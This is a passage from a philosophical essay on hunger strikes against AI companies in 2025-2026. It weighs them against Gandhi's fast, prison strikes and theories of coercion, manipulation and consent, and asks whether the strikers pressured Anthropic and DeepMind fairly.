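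So the objection doesn't condemn hunger strikes as such. A rule against only those with unjust demands would still allow a fast by anybody who feels certain that their cause is just. Ambedkar came close to proposing this rule before Gandhi's fast, when he called the fast "worthy of a far better cause" and said he could have understood one to stop riots between Hindus and Muslims. Gandhi agreed that nobody should use his methods for an unjust cause. But he was sure that separate electorates would harm the untouchables, and Ambedkar was just as sure that the untouchables needed them. Reichstadter and Amodei disagree in the same way about Anthropic.

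Pity is also not a good reason to meet a demand, even a just one. If Anthropic gave up recursive self-improvement because its staff couldn't bear to watch Callender go hungry, the strikers would get what they wanted, but the staff would not have learned why the company should stop, and it could start again once he went home.

Something like this seems to have happened with India's temples, most of which did not admit untouchables. During Gandhi's fast, volunteers held a ballot at seven prominent temples in Bombay, and worshippers voted by 24,797 to 445 to let them in. Most of the seven then opened their doors. Pyarelal wrote that the age-old citadel of untouchability "had been levelled to the ground". By 1939, according to official figures that Ambedkar cites, 142 temples had opened across the Bombay Presidency, but 121 were ownerless roadside shrines where nobody worshipped. In 1943 a Bombay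 newspaper sympathetic to Gandhi judged that access to temples and hotels was nearly back to what it had been before his fast. Some who voted to admit untouchables had no doubt changed their minds for good, but many may have voted mainly to save Gandhi.

ThePrint reports that after the Pact, Gandhi told the untouchables they could hold his life "hostage" to make sure its spirit was honoured. He was now prepared to starve to make caste Hindus treat them better. In September he had been prepared to starve to take away electoral rights that Ambedkar wanted for them, and his hunger would have been equally persuasive both times.

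### Strikes and boycotts

Labour strikes also give people a reason to yield that is unrelated to the merits of the demand, so if that alone made a protest blackmail, every labour strike would be blackmail. Bus drivers who strike for higher pay cause harm that continues until the company pays, and the company loses just as much money if the drivers are being greedy. Consumer boycotts work in much the same way. Democracies generally allow both, so a critic of hunger strikes has to explain how hunger strikes differ.

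Strikes and boycotts usually need many people, while a fast can begin with one. If Reichstadter had cancelled a Claude subscription, Anthropic would not have noticed. To hurt the company, he would have had to persuade thousands of other customers, and a silly cause would probably have failed at that stage. This difference gives the "any cause" objection some force, but less than it appears to have, because a lone faster without public support may not have much power either. Anthropic, for example, ignored Reichstadter for thirty days and kept growing.

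A boycott that needs many participants can still serve a bad cause. In 1935 untouchable families in the village of Kavitha, in Gujarat, asked for their children to attend the common school. Caste Hindus responded by boycotting more than 100 families, denying them farm work, grazing for their animals and buttermilk for their children. Somebody also poured kerosene into their well. The families gave in, and one of their leaders had to swear that they would not try again. This doesn't show that boycotting a polluting factory is wrong, because people judge a boycott by what it demands and whom it hurts. They can judge a hunger strike the same way. Gandhi's fast does badly by that standard because it hurt the untouchables, while Reichstadter's does better because it was aimed at a rich company that could easily withstand it.

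A more important difference is that bus drivers and boycotters withhold something the company wants, their labour or their custom, while a hunger striker withholds food from himself, which does the company no direct harm. He can hurt it only through people's feelings about him, whether they are staff who pass him or customers who read about him. The pressure is therefore greatest on people who care whether a stranger starves. An executive who doesn't care can walk past a hunger striker and feel nothing, though he could still lose a fortune in a boycott.

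## The view that coercive protest can be justified

Some defenders of hunger strikes concede that the tactic puts people under pressure that has little to do with the merits of the demand. Bus drivers who strike put the same kind of pressure on their employers, and are sometimes right to. Delmas, one of these defenders, thinks that people who threaten to starve to win a concession coerce their target and are violent, though only towards themselves. But she uses "coercion" for any way of constraining another person, fair or unfair, so calling a hunger strike coercive leaves open whether it is wrong.

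She developed her argument for prisoners. Ajay Kumar, who had feared for his life in India, asked the United States for asylum in August 2018, and immigration officials detained him for more than a year. In July 2019 he stopped eating, and five other Indian asylum seekers joined him. Inquest describes a video in which five guards pin him to a hospital bed while staff take three attempts to force a feeding tube through his nose. He fasted for 76 days, and officials released him that September.

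Lawyers usually defend people like Kumar by appealing to the right to refuse medical treatment or the right to free speech. Delmas thinks both defences are too weak. The right to refuse treatment may prevent force-feeding, but it doesn't protect a striker from being put in solitary confinement instead. It also treats him as a patient making a private choice, when he is trying to win concessions from the prison. Free speech protects him only a little better, because American courts let prisons restrict it heavily and often reply that he could have filed a complaint. Both defences also rely on describing the strike as peaceful and non-coercive, so they become harder to sustain once a prison shows that the strike disrupts its work.

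### Delmas on petition and resistance

Delmas replaces these defences with two arguments of her own. One is based on how much control guards have over prisoners' lives. Guards decide whether to take a cry for help seriously and whether to pass a complaint to their superiors, which makes abuse easy to commit and hard to report. She argues that people under such control must have some way to raise the alarm and have wrongs put right.

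The official ways for prisoners to complain often fail. American prisons mostly handle complaints internally, even when they are about staff, and a prisoner who reports a sexual assault can wait months or even years for an answer. A 1996 law made it harder for prisoners to go to court. Albert Woodfox, who spent more than four decades in solitary confinement in Louisiana, wrote that he and his fellow prisoners always tried the permitted channels without success, and that hunger strikes were their most effective protest. Delmas concludes that refusing food can be a form of petition to the authorities, and that the law should protect it under the existing right to petition the government.

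Delmas proposes a modest legal right. A prison would have to record the striker's demands, provide independent doctors, allow contact with lawyers and journalists, and trigger an outside inquiry, without punishing or force-feeding anyone. It would not have to grant the demands, so Delmas can extend the right even to Breivik, who wanted a better PlayStation. Such protections matter because prisons can make hunger strikes expensive for prisoners. Pennsylvania's prisons charge strikers $25 for each compulsory daily medical visit, about 49 hours' pay even at the top of the usual prison wage.

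One objection is that a well-run prison with a fair complaints system would not need such a right. Delmas concedes that an ideal prison could do without it if the right were unreasonably burdensome. But real prisons overlook some complaints, and she points out that Norway and New Zealand already treat a hunger strike as a reason to speed up a review.

Her other argument applies to prisoners who expect nothing from the authorities or reject their right to rule. It rests on a right to resist oppression, adapted from the political theorist Alex Gourevitch's defence of labour strikes. She counts a prison as oppressive when its normal workings exploit people, isolate them, leave them powerless, or expose them to violence and neglect. Prisoners have an interest in being free of this oppression and in using their own powers to fight it. Hunger strikes serve the first interest because they often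 work. *Starving for change* (Scanlan, Stoll and Lumm, 2008) covers hunger strikes between 1906 and 2004, and Delmas uses its data to put the success rate of prison strikes at nearly half. Even a failed strike serves the second interest, because it lets prisoners act for themselves where they have few chances to.

Delmas admits it is puzzling that hunger strikes ever work as threats, since a hunger striker, unlike a mugger, threatens his own life. She explains it by pointing to prisons' duty to keep prisoners alive and healthy, which a hunger striker makes hard to fulfil unless the prison gives way.

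She also suggests that a strike may be justified if it gives the authorities a new reason to do something they should be doing anyway, such as treating the sick. On her account, a strike is presumptively unjustified if it gives them a new reason to do something they have no obligation to do, such as upgrading a games console.

Critics could ask whether prisoners who are justified in coercing their jailers are also justified in rioting or escaping. Delmas thinks the right to resist can justify a particular uprising, such as the one at Attica prison in New York in 1971. But justifying a general right to riot would require evidence that riots usually work and that their violence is necessary and proportionate.

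This partly answers the charge of blackmail. If two men fast outside Anthropic for opposite demands, their hunger is equally persuasive, but at most one of them is justified under Delmas's test. However, applying the test requires knowing what the target ought to do, which is easy when a prison neglects sick prisoners and much harder in Anthropic's case.

### Aitchison on people without a say

In *Fragility as strength*, Aitchison (2021) puts more weight on political exclusion. He describes hunger striking as a "surrogate right to political action and participation". A detained migrant can't vote and may have no safe way to campaign, so refusing food takes the place of the political acts open to other people. Faculti's *Fragility as strength* (2022), a page introducing an interview with Aitchison, lists communicative, coercive and expressive roles for a hunger strike. The same fast can therefore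 send a message, apply pressure and assert dignity.

Aitchison places hunger strikes somewhere between ordinary democratic protest and violent militancy, because strikers harm only themselves. He also rejects the comparison with emotional blackmail, arguing that it ignores how much more powerful the state is than a detainee. In *Self-harm in immigration detention*, Aitchison and Essex (2022) extend the argument to self-harm more generally. Using interviews with people from Australia's offshore detention system, they argue that self-harm there can be political resistance as well as a medical problem.

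The reply about power is incomplete, since a person with little power can still make an unreasonable demand. Their lack of power helps explain why they need this method, but they have to defend the demand separately.

Aitchison's *Domination and Disobedience* (2018) gives a more general theory of when protesters in a democracy may use coercion. He distinguishes people who lost a vote from people who never had a proper say. Those who lost had a chance to influence the decision and may win next time, while an undocumented migrant has little prospect of either.

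His central idea is domination, or being subject to a power that one cannot hold to account. He thinks domination can justify coercive protest only if it is both intense and entrenched, because officials in every democracy have some unchecked power. Domination is intense when it seriously damages the prospects of people alive now or in the future, and entrenched when those in power have distorted politics so much that good arguments no longer change anything.

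Ordinary citizens can be in this position too. Companies can fund politicians, lobby them and threaten to move jobs abroad until every major party offers voters a policy that suits business. Aitchison gives the example of climate change, where he thinks campaigners won the public argument for cutting emissions long ago but the fossil fuel industry's influence has kept governments from acting. In such cases protesters may put pressure on the companies directly, as environmental activists did when they occupied land in North Dakota to stop an oil pipeline. Rawls would not have allowed this, because he thought civil disobedience should not be a threat.

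Other recent theorists, Kimberley Brownlee, William Smith and Daniel Markovits, take a position in between. They accept limited coercion to get a neglected issue discussed, but not to dictate what people then decide. Aitchison thinks they trust discussion too much, because a lobby that kept an issue off the agenda will still be powerful once the discussion begins. Even so, Reichstadter's fast fits their narrower rule quite well, since a conversation would have ended it.

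Aitchison sets his own limits on coercive protest. Protesters should not overthrow the democratic system, should give honest reasons for their actions, should avoid using fear as a weapon, and should answer, as far as they can, to the people they claim to be helping. He criticizes the political theorist John Medearis for suggesting that coercion is so common in politics that activists need no special justification for using it. If that were true, activists could hardly complain when corporations used coercion against them.

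### Where the prisoner analogy breaks down

Delmas doesn't extend her argument to people who are not in custody. She writes that hunger strikers in public places "do not need a right to hunger strike; they need a right to protest." The legal right she defends depends more on where someone fasts than on why, and she applies it even to a 2021 strike across seven Canadian prisons and jails over unmarked graves at residential schools for Indigenous children. If Kaufmyn had refused food during her two weeks in jail to protest against superintelligence, that right would have protected her from punishment and force-feeding. Reichstadter was not in custody, and Anthropic had no duty to feed him.

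Scanlan and colleagues found that fewer than a third of the hunger strikes in their data took place in prisons, although their news sources probably missed many strikes that officials kept quiet. But they also found that the tactic appeals to the powerless and tends to appear when people have few political opportunities. Machin similarly discusses hunger strikes by people who have "only their body left" as an instrument of protest. Reichstadter, by contrast, still had every ordinary political means, including the courts.

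The campaigners' political defeats also look more like losing votes than being excluded from politics. One elected president issued the executive order on AI and the next one rescinded it. If a campaigner may use coercion to reverse such a defeat, so may someone who wants AI companies to move faster. A fast is less valuable as an assertion of agency for a man who has many other ways to act.

### The argument from consent

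The strikers can reply that they have no vote on what AI companies build. Reichstadter can help choose a senator but not whether Anthropic trains its next model, and his children can't vote at all. If the model might kill them, the company is imposing a risk of death on people who never agreed to it. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the resignation of Coxon, who called this gambling, though people normally gamble with their own money. A doctor who wants to test a risky drug must get each patient's consent first, even if the drug might save millions of others.

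This part of the prisoner's situation does apply to a free citizen, because a powerful organisation controls something he needs to survive and isn't accountable to him. The usual remedy is for the government to hold the organisation accountable. But the technology investors who fund pro-industry candidates have the sort of private influence that worries Aitchison.

Foreigners have an even better case. Shadrach, who fasted in India, presumably had no vote in the United States or China, yet an American policy on AI could kill an Indian as easily as an American. Shadrach therefore fits Aitchison's picture of someone who needs a substitute for a vote better than anyone else who has fasted against AI.

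The obvious reply is that a modern society could not work if everyone could veto the risks that others impose on them. Drivers and airlines put strangers in danger every day without asking them. People tolerate this because each risk is small, most people share the benefits, and they can change the laws that govern driving and flying. Anthropic could say the same about AI. A pause would also affect people who had never agreed to it, such as a patient who died waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to discover.

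Extinction is different, though, because nobody would be left to compensate the victims or change the law, whereas the survivors of a bad year on the roads can lower the speed limit. But how much the lack of consent matters still depends on the odds of extinction, which must be estimated separately. Among eight billion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everybody amounts to eight deaths on average, fewer than American roads cause on an ordinary day. At one in a hundred, the average is 80 million, about as many as died in the Second World War.

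It is also unclear whether the industry's political influence is entrenched in Aitchison's sense. The investors' money shows that they want to shape AI policy, but not that voters would have chosen a pause without it. Aitchison could argue that the public had already accepted the case for cutting emissions, but campaigners for a pause in 2025 were still trying to get people to listen.

Even if the consent argument succeeds, the natural remedy for failing to ask the public is to ask it. If Reichstadter had forced Anthropic to close, he would instead have decided the matter himself for everyone who wanted what the company was building. He said he was acting for the whole of society, but he could not answer to all of it, as Aitchison would want him to.

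His best reply is that a halt keeps the decision open, because a company can resume work if the public wants it to, but people can't reverse a decision to continue if it has killed them. This is a good argument for a temporary pause while governments decide, and an even better one for demanding an explanation or a public vote. It is a much weaker argument for the permanent ban that Stop AI wants.

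### Testing Reichstadter's fast

Combining Delmas's and Aitchison's arguments gives five conditions for justified coercive protest. The protest should oppose a serious wrong, come after ordinary channels have failed, apply pressure in proportion to the wrong, be no more harmful than any equally effective method, and have some prospect of success. Applying these conditions to Reichstadter's 2025 fast requires assuming that it put real pressure on Anthropic, which is disputable. His two aims, a meeting with Amodei and a halt to Anthropic's work, also need to be judged separately because the conditions give very different results for each.

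In his statement in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, Reichstadter wrote that AI systems were already doing serious harm to society and threatened to destroy life on Earth. The existing harms might justify regulation or lawsuits, but it would be hard to justify closing all of Anthropic without the threat of catastrophe. Whether the wrong is serious enough to justify coercive protest therefore depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is.

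The demand for a meeting requires less justification. If Amodei accepts that his work endangers people, they can fairly ask why he thinks it is permissible, even if the danger is small. But Amodei often talks about AI risk in public, and he could reply that owing everyone an explanation doesn't oblige him to meet Reichstadter.

Ordinary channels had produced disappointing results for the campaign as a whole, but they were still open. Whether they had failed depends on how soon the danger might arrive as well as how likely it is. People can wait through several elections if they expect a catastrophe in thirty years, but not even until the next one if they expect it within a year. However likely the danger is, Reichstadter's hunger strike for a meeting is hard to justify as a last resort, because there is no record that he had asked for one before he stopped eating. Woodfox, by contrast, tried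 the prison's own procedures first.

The smaller demand is also easier to justify as proportionate. An hour of Amodei's time is little to ask even if the chance of catastrophe is tiny. Anthropic's staff and investors would lose a great deal from a halt, which would be justified only if it made people safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that the chance would fall to 9.9% if Anthropic stopped. The reduction would save 8 million lives on average, which would justify considerable pressure on one company. But if a less careful company took Anthropic's place and the chance rose to 10.5%, stopping would cause 40 million more deaths on average. A high probability of catastrophe therefore makes it more important to get the decision right, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should stop. Reichstadter tried to deal with this problem by asking the company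 to help end the race for everyone, which is a more sensible demand but even less within Amodei's power to grant.

The fast was a fairly good choice of method. It obstructed people far less than the chain on OpenAI's doors, and Reichstadter took nearly all the physical harm on himself. He could have done less harm still by sitting outside every day without fasting, or by announcing a fixed number of days, as Sheremet did. A vigil might have attracted less notice, but a fast with a limit would probably have attracted almost as much as the open-ended one and put less pressure on anyone worried about his survival. This judgment hardly depends on the odds of catastrophe, since a method that works as well and does less harm is better at any level of risk.

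A protester has to judge the chance of success beforehand. The success rate of prisoners' hunger strikes is a poor guide, because a prison often has the power to grant what prisoners ask and a duty to look after them. On 1 September Reichstadter had almost no chance of getting Anthropic, a fast-growing company, to shut down its main business, but he had a reasonable chance of a meeting, because many people there shared some of his fears. If the danger is great enough, even a very small chance of stopping it may be worth taking, provided the attempt doesn't make it harder for other campaigners to succeed.

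## Whether the AI strikes left their targets a free choice

Judging Reichstadter's fast by those five conditions meant assuming that it put real pressure on Anthropic. It may not have, since the company ignored him for thirty days. A target's freedom depends partly on what happens if it refuses and partly on how the striker's hunger affects people's judgment. Anthropic could have been free to refuse even if concern for Reichstadter affected the judgment of one of its engineers.

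### What makes a proposal a threat

Most philosophers who write about threats start from Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion lists his conditions in simplified form. For example, a robber wants to stop a woman from keeping her purse, so he tells her he will shoot her if she keeps it. He coerces her if being shot would make keeping the purse worse for her than giving it up, if she believes him, and if she hands it over partly to avoid being shot. A hunger striker wants to stop a company from refusing his demand, and he tells its managers that he will keep starving outside their door if they refuse.

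The robber himself would cause the harm. A neighbour who tells the woman that her ceiling will collapse unless she mends the roof is only warning her, because he doesn't control the rain. A hunger striker has partial control, because he decides when he eats, but reporters decide whether to write about him and the public decides whom to blame.

The harm must also leave the target worse off than a baseline, which for Nozick could be either the normal course of events or the morally required one. Harry Frankfurt thought the normal course of events was an unreliable guide. In his example, described in the lecture handout *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a merchant raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a worse offer. Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which takes away the proposer's contribution. The merchant hasn't threatened his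 customers, because without him they would have nothing to buy. But an open-ended fast looks like a threat on this baseline, since the company would have one fewer problem if the hunger striker weren't there.

Reichstadter's strike looks much less like coercion when judged against a moral baseline. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion the encyclopedia treats as the current standard, thinks a proposal coerces only if it meets two requirements. Refusing must leave the target worse off than they ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate their rights, and the target must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Anthropic has no right to have Reichstadter eat. It also had a reasonable alternative to giving in, which was to carry on as usual, as it did.

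*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes accounts like Nozick's as "coercee-focused", because they explain coercion by how the target's situation changes. Other philosophers pay more attention to the person making the threat. On one such account, which Kiener summarises, a coercer uses a large difference in power to limit what someone else can do. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion when Reichstadter held his hunger strike in September 2025, so any large difference in power between them was in the company's favour.

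On some of these accounts, an open-ended fast can therefore count as a weak threat, depending on its terms.

### How much each striker threatened

Shadrach threatened neither the American nor the Chinese government. Shadrach promised to fast for at least eighteen days but not to the death, and did not say that the fast would last longer if the two countries failed to sign a treaty, so neither government would face a penalty for refusing. Shadrach did warn that anyone who used physical force to stop the fast would regret it on their deathbed. Parker's planned four days outside Anthropic also put hardly any pressure on the company.

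Sheremet did set a condition, which was that he would stay outside DeepMind for one to three weeks unless Google acted. But if Google refused, the worst it faced was a few weeks of his hunger strike on the pavement.

Trazzi gave Hassabis more to worry about by announcing no limit to his strike, but he asked for very little. One commenter thought DeepMind might even benefit from making the conditional promise. If so, the strike was an odd mixture of threat and offer.

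*Coercive Offers* sets out and criticizes the philosopher Hillel Steiner's way of sorting such cases. Steiner compared how well off the target would be if it agreed, if it refused, and if nobody had made the proposal. Compared with no proposal, an offer leaves the target better off if it agrees and no worse off if it refuses. A threat leaves the target worse off if it agrees and worse still if it refuses. A "throffer" leaves the target better off if it agrees and worse off if it refuses. Hassabis might have gained some goodwill by agreeing and lost some by refusing, which would make Trazzi's strike a throffer.

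The encyclopedia groups throffers with threats, because refusing still leaves the target worse off. That seems a harsh description of what Trazzi did. He was courteous to Hassabis, asked him for a one-sentence statement, and went home after about a week without getting it. Hassabis could easily bear any loss of goodwill from staying silent.

Trazzi's method had a different problem. He wanted to establish publicly that the head of a frontier AI company was willing to stop if the others did. If Hassabis had said so while two men were on hunger strike outside, nobody could have told whether he meant it or just wanted them to eat. His similar answer at Davos four months later, when no hunger striker was waiting for it, is better evidence of what he thinks.

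Reichstadter demanded much more and set no end date for his fast. But a meeting would have ended it, so Amodei only had to choose between giving up an hour and letting the fast continue. That put some pressure on him to meet, but he remained free to refuse.

If Amodei had agreed, it would have been hard to say why. Kiener imagines a robbery victim who thinks the gun is a fake but hands over her money because she pities the robber. Most theorists would say that he hasn't coerced her, since she isn't trying to avoid the harm he threatened. In a hunger strike, pity is hard to separate from the wish to avoid the threatened harm, because the harm that the striker threatens is the same suffering that makes people pity him. If Amodei had come downstairs because he couldn't bear to see Reichstadter get any thinner, he would have been both acting from pity and giving in to the threat.

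There is no clear record of Reichstadter's terms at City Hall in 2026, so nobody can judge that fast in the same way.

### Callender and the bad press

TechSpot lists eight conditions for Callender's fast. Anthropic could meet only two of them by itself, the warning and the halt. The company has no choice about the conditions that depend on governments.

The conditions that let Callender leave for his own reasons weaken the threat further. Nozick thought a threat coerces only if the target believes it, and Anthropic's managers could reasonably conclude Callender would go home eventually even if they did nothing.

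But Ferreira quotes Callender as saying that it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to fast for more than 40 days "to pressure them". If he had said only that a long fast would look bad, he might have been making a prediction, since he doesn't control the coverage. But he does decide how long he fasts, and he said the purpose of fasting that long would be to pressure Anthropic. This is the closest any of the AI strikers has come to a plain threat.

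John Stuart Mill would probably have called it attempted coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, *On Liberty* put "the moral coercion of public opinion" alongside legal penalties as a means of controlling people. Mill thought society could use either only to prevent harm to others. Callender could accept this, since he believes he is preventing harm to others. Most later philosophers use "coercion" more narrowly and leave out mere disapproval.

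Some theorists who prefer a moral baseline would also ask how the bad press is connected to the demand. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, but these theorists object to using the report to get an unrelated favour. Callender's case is less clear because a long fast would probably draw two kinds of criticism. Newspapers might criticize Anthropic for telling investors about a danger that it won't print on its products, which is directly relevant to his demand for a warning. They might also criticize it for letting a 22-year-old waste away, in which case he would be using a different complaint to get the warning.

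Even so, Anthropic can refuse him, because a company of its size can survive a month of embarrassment. Its shares had begun trading only days before his protest started, in the largest public offering ever, according to Davis.

### Why hunger works mainly on small demands

Executives who care nothing about the moral question may still do a calculation. Imagine that a striker's death would cost their company 50 units in lost customers, staff and reputation, and that they think there is a 2% chance he will die if they refuse. (All the numbers here are invented.) On average, refusing then costs them:

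50 × 0.02 = 1 unit

If the striker wants something that would mean a loss of 0.5 units for the executives, such as a short meeting, they should agree even if they think he is wrong about everything, because refusing means an expected loss of 1 unit. If he wants something that would mean a loss of 1,000 units, such as an end to their main research programme, they should refuse, because they would lose only 50 by refusing even if he were certain to die. Executives who dread the worst case might accept a loss of a little more than 1 unit to avoid it, but nowhere near 1,000.

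Under Nozick's conditions, the striker can't coerce the company into closing the programme, because the company is still better off refusing. He may still be making a threat. *Coercive Offers* points out, against Steiner, that a proposal can be an offer even if the target would do better to turn it down. By the same reasoning, a proposal can be a threat even if it is too weak to be worth obeying.

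The fast makes the company willing to lose up to 1 unit by agreeing, when otherwise it would have accepted no loss. It changes the decision only when the loss from agreeing is between 0 and 1. The striker's arguments, however, can change the size of the loss. Suppose they persuade the board that a halt would prevent a disaster for everyone, including the company, so that the company would lose 0.8 units overall instead of 1,000. The fast could then lead the board to agree by making up for the last 0.8 units, but the arguments would have removed the other 999.2.

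Samin reached a similar conclusion without using numbers. He thought a hunger strike by a few outsiders would not realistically lead AI companies to grant the strikers' political demands.

A striker's terms also affect the calculation. If Sheremet's three-week limit reduced the chance of his death to 0.1%, the company would lose only 0.05 units from that risk by refusing him. Bad publicity can also harm a company. If forty days of unflattering articles would harm Anthropic by 3 units, Callender could put more pressure on it by staying alive and visible than Reichstadter did through a small risk of dying. Granting a meeting could attract other strikers. If that caused another 0.6 units of trouble, the total loss from the meeting would be 1.1 units, and the company would do better to stay silent. This may partly explain why neither Anthropic nor DeepMind replied.

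A modest demand seems fairer to the target than an enormous one, but the target is much more likely to grant it just to get rid of the striker. How much this matters depends on what the striker asks for. If Amodei had met Reichstadter only to avoid embarrassment, Reichstadter could still have made his case, and Amodei could still have rejected it afterward. But if a striker demanded a statement of belief, the public would learn very little from one given grudgingly.

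Executives who agree for this sort of reason haven't made a mistake, but they might still feel manipulated. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses a case of this kind from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that they will have to take him. Half an hour later the police bring him back and the clinic admits him. Smith deceived the police, who thought he was suicidal, but he had told the officer exactly what he was going to do. He changed the situation until admitting him was the only sensible choice, which Noggle calls situational manipulation.

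A hunger striker also announces his plan and then changes the target's situation. Smith changed the situation so much that the officer had no workable alternative, but Reichstadter left Anthropic with one, which the company used for a month.

### Guilt about the work and guilt about the hunger

The calculation leaves out the executive's feelings. Most people who pass a hunger striker feel something, and guilt can affect their judgment even when refusing would not harm them in any other way.

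An engineer at Anthropic who works on recursive self-improvement might feel guilty each morning as she passes Callender. Her guilt might be about her work, because his sign reminds her that she may be helping to build something that could kill people, or about his hunger, because her company could end his suffering.

These feelings differ in what would end them, and only the guilt about her work depends on the reasons for and against it. If the evidence convinced her that the work was safe, she would have no more reason to feel guilty about it, but Callender would be just as hungry. If he ate, she could stop feeling guilty about him, but her work would be as dangerous as before.

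Noggle writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation that, on theories that treat manipulation as trickery, a guilt trip is manipulative because the guilt is inappropriate or excessive. On these theories, Callender does nothing manipulative if he makes the engineer feel guilty about work that really is reckless.

The theorists disagree about whether a striker who is sincere but mistaken is manipulating people. Some, including Claudia Mills, think a manipulator must know that the reasons he offers are bad, while others, including Jason Hanna, think the reasons only have to be bad. Callender and Reichstadter seem to believe sincerely that Anthropic's work is reckless. If the work is justified, then on Mills's view they made a bad argument honestly and did not manipulate anyone, but on Hanna's view they may have manipulated the staff without realising it. On either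 view, the engineer can defend herself by examining the argument.

An employee who feels guilty about the hunger has no argument to examine, so she can't defend herself against the guilt that way. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whose conditions for honest persuasion Noggle sets out, wants persuaders to offer others the same reasons that convinced them. Any emotion they arouse should be one they genuinely feel, and it should have the same cause in both people. Reichstadter meets these conditions when he tells people that he fears for his children's lives because of AI, since he hopes they will come to fear AI on the same grounds. But he didn't turn against superintelligence because somebody was hungry. If an employee agrees with him because he is hungry, she is acting on a reason that he would not accept.

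Dowding meant these conditions as an ideal, so a persuader who breaks one is not necessarily a manipulator. Plenty of legitimate persuasion stirs people's feelings. The encyclopedia gives the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which don't seem manipulative even when they tell smokers nothing new. A hunger striker outside Anthropic's door differs from those pictures because his thinness shows the effects of fasting rather than the dangers of AI.

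The philosopher Massimo Renzo's account is stricter. He thinks that people manipulate others if they deliberately interfere with their ability to respond to reasons, which includes getting them to do the right thing for the wrong reason. On this account, even if Anthropic ought to stop its work on recursive self-improvement, a striker who deliberately used pity to make it stop would have manipulated the people who decided. A striker who wanted people to think about AI, and was sorry that they thought mostly about his health, would not have manipulated them. It is usually hard to know which a striker intends. Callender's remark about pressure is some evidence of the first intention, and Trazzi's invitation to come and argue outside the office is some evidence of the second.

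Noggle's own theory, discussed in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026), covers pressure as well as trickery. He holds that manipulators work by getting people to make mistakes. When they use pressure, the mistake is akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment. If the engineer reads everything, concludes that her work makes the world safer, and resigns anyway because she can't stand to walk past Callender again, pressure has led her to make this mistake. The executive who gives up half a unit to save a whole one has made no mistake, so on this theory he has yielded to pressure without being manipulated, even though he was the one the striker named.

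The encyclopedia leaves open whether pressure always works through akrasia, or acting against one's own judgment, and the case of Smith suggests that it doesn't. But the theory fits the most troubling effect a hunger strike would have, which is that someone might think the question through and then not act on her answer.

### Whether the two kinds of guilt can be kept apart

A defender of the strikers could reply that it can be right to feel bad about a hungry man. The construction worker who gave Reichstadter water had a good reason to do so. Someone who walks past a person in distress every day without a word may well feel ashamed, perhaps rightly.

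Reichstadter's hunger gives an Anthropic employee a reason to bring him water, or perhaps to listen to him for ten minutes, but not a reason to think the company should stop training models. His request for a meeting looks better in this respect than his demand for a halt, because hearing someone out is close to an ordinary kindness.

The two kinds of guilt also affect each other. In an earlier version of his theory, Noggle suggested that people can go wrong by paying too much attention to something that matters little to their choice. A fast may help at first, if it makes an engineer face a question she has been putting off. But by the fourth week she may be thinking of little except how ill the striker looks, so that his hunger distracts her from that question.

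A striker's hunger may also push an employee's guilt beyond what is appropriate. Suppose she has good reason to feel uneasy about one project and to raise it with her manager. If the fast makes her so miserable that she quits her job and abandons a safety project she believes in, it has led her to do far more than her doubts justified. She would find it very hard to tell how much of her misery came from the project and how much from the fast.

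### Executives, employees and passers-by

Executives are under the clearest pressure because they can grant the demand. They can also avoid that pressure most easily, by taking a car into the building, leaving the reply to a press office, or saying nothing. If Anthropic's work is wrong, they also have the most reason to feel guilty, since they chose the work and can stop it. Reichstadter was therefore right to address his letter to Amodei. The letter mostly asked for an explanation or a change of course, which Amodei could consider on its merits.

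Most employees face no threat, because the strikers haven't offered them a bargain. A junior engineer can't shorten a fast by agreeing with the striker, or even by resigning. But she may see him twice a day, and she can't leave the problem to a press office. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has suggested that manipulators can sometimes succeed by wearing people down until those people form intentions that don't reflect their own values. A striker who sits beside the same door for thirty days could do this to an employee without meaning to.

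Employees also differ in how much responsibility they have for the work. A researcher who designs training methods bears some responsibility if those methods are dangerous. The security guard who received Reichstadter's letter in the lobby had no say in the work and little reason to feel guilty about it, but could feel as bad as anyone about a man starving outside. Since the sight of him affects everyone who uses the entrance, some of the pressure is bound to fall on people who have done nothing wrong and can't change anything.

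Passers-by have the most freedom. They don't work for the company, can't grant the demand, and may never use that street again. A tourist who reads Reichstadter's chalkboard and walks on loses nothing by refusing him. She may feel guilty that she has never thought about the subject, but she can relieve that guilt by thinking about it.

The strikers sometimes ask passers-by for small favours. Callender wanted Californians to phone their governor about recursive self-improvement, and the call takes only five minutes, so pity can be reason enough to make it. A woman who has talked to Callender and doubts that he is right might still call because she feels sorry for him. The governor's office would then record her as a voter who wants a law on recursive self-improvement, although she called only because she wanted him to eat.

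## What the strikes achieved

A hunger strike can get results without changing anybody's mind, because a governor's office counts a phone call made out of pity the same as one made out of conviction. The AI strikes could have won a concession from a company or government, drawn press attention to the danger, made the public more worried about it, or brought new people into the campaign.

Changes in opinion and recruitment are hard to trace to the strikes because concern about AI was already rising for other reasons. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which appeared soon after the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, describes widespread anxiety about lost jobs, cyberattacks, surveillance and new data centres. It cites an NBC News poll in which American voters had a worse opinion of AI, on balance, than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

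### Concessions

There is no record of any AI company or government granting a hunger striker's demand. Callender was still fasting on 2 December 2026, so the outcome of his strike is not yet known. Hassabis came closest to a concession with his answer about a pause at Davos, but no evidence connects it to the London fast.

An acquaintance had told Trazzi beforehand that he would probably get nothing. The acquaintance argued that DeepMind could safely ignore Trazzi if he wasn't willing to die. If he was willing, DeepMind should still ignore him, and he would be throwing away everything he could have done for the cause alive.

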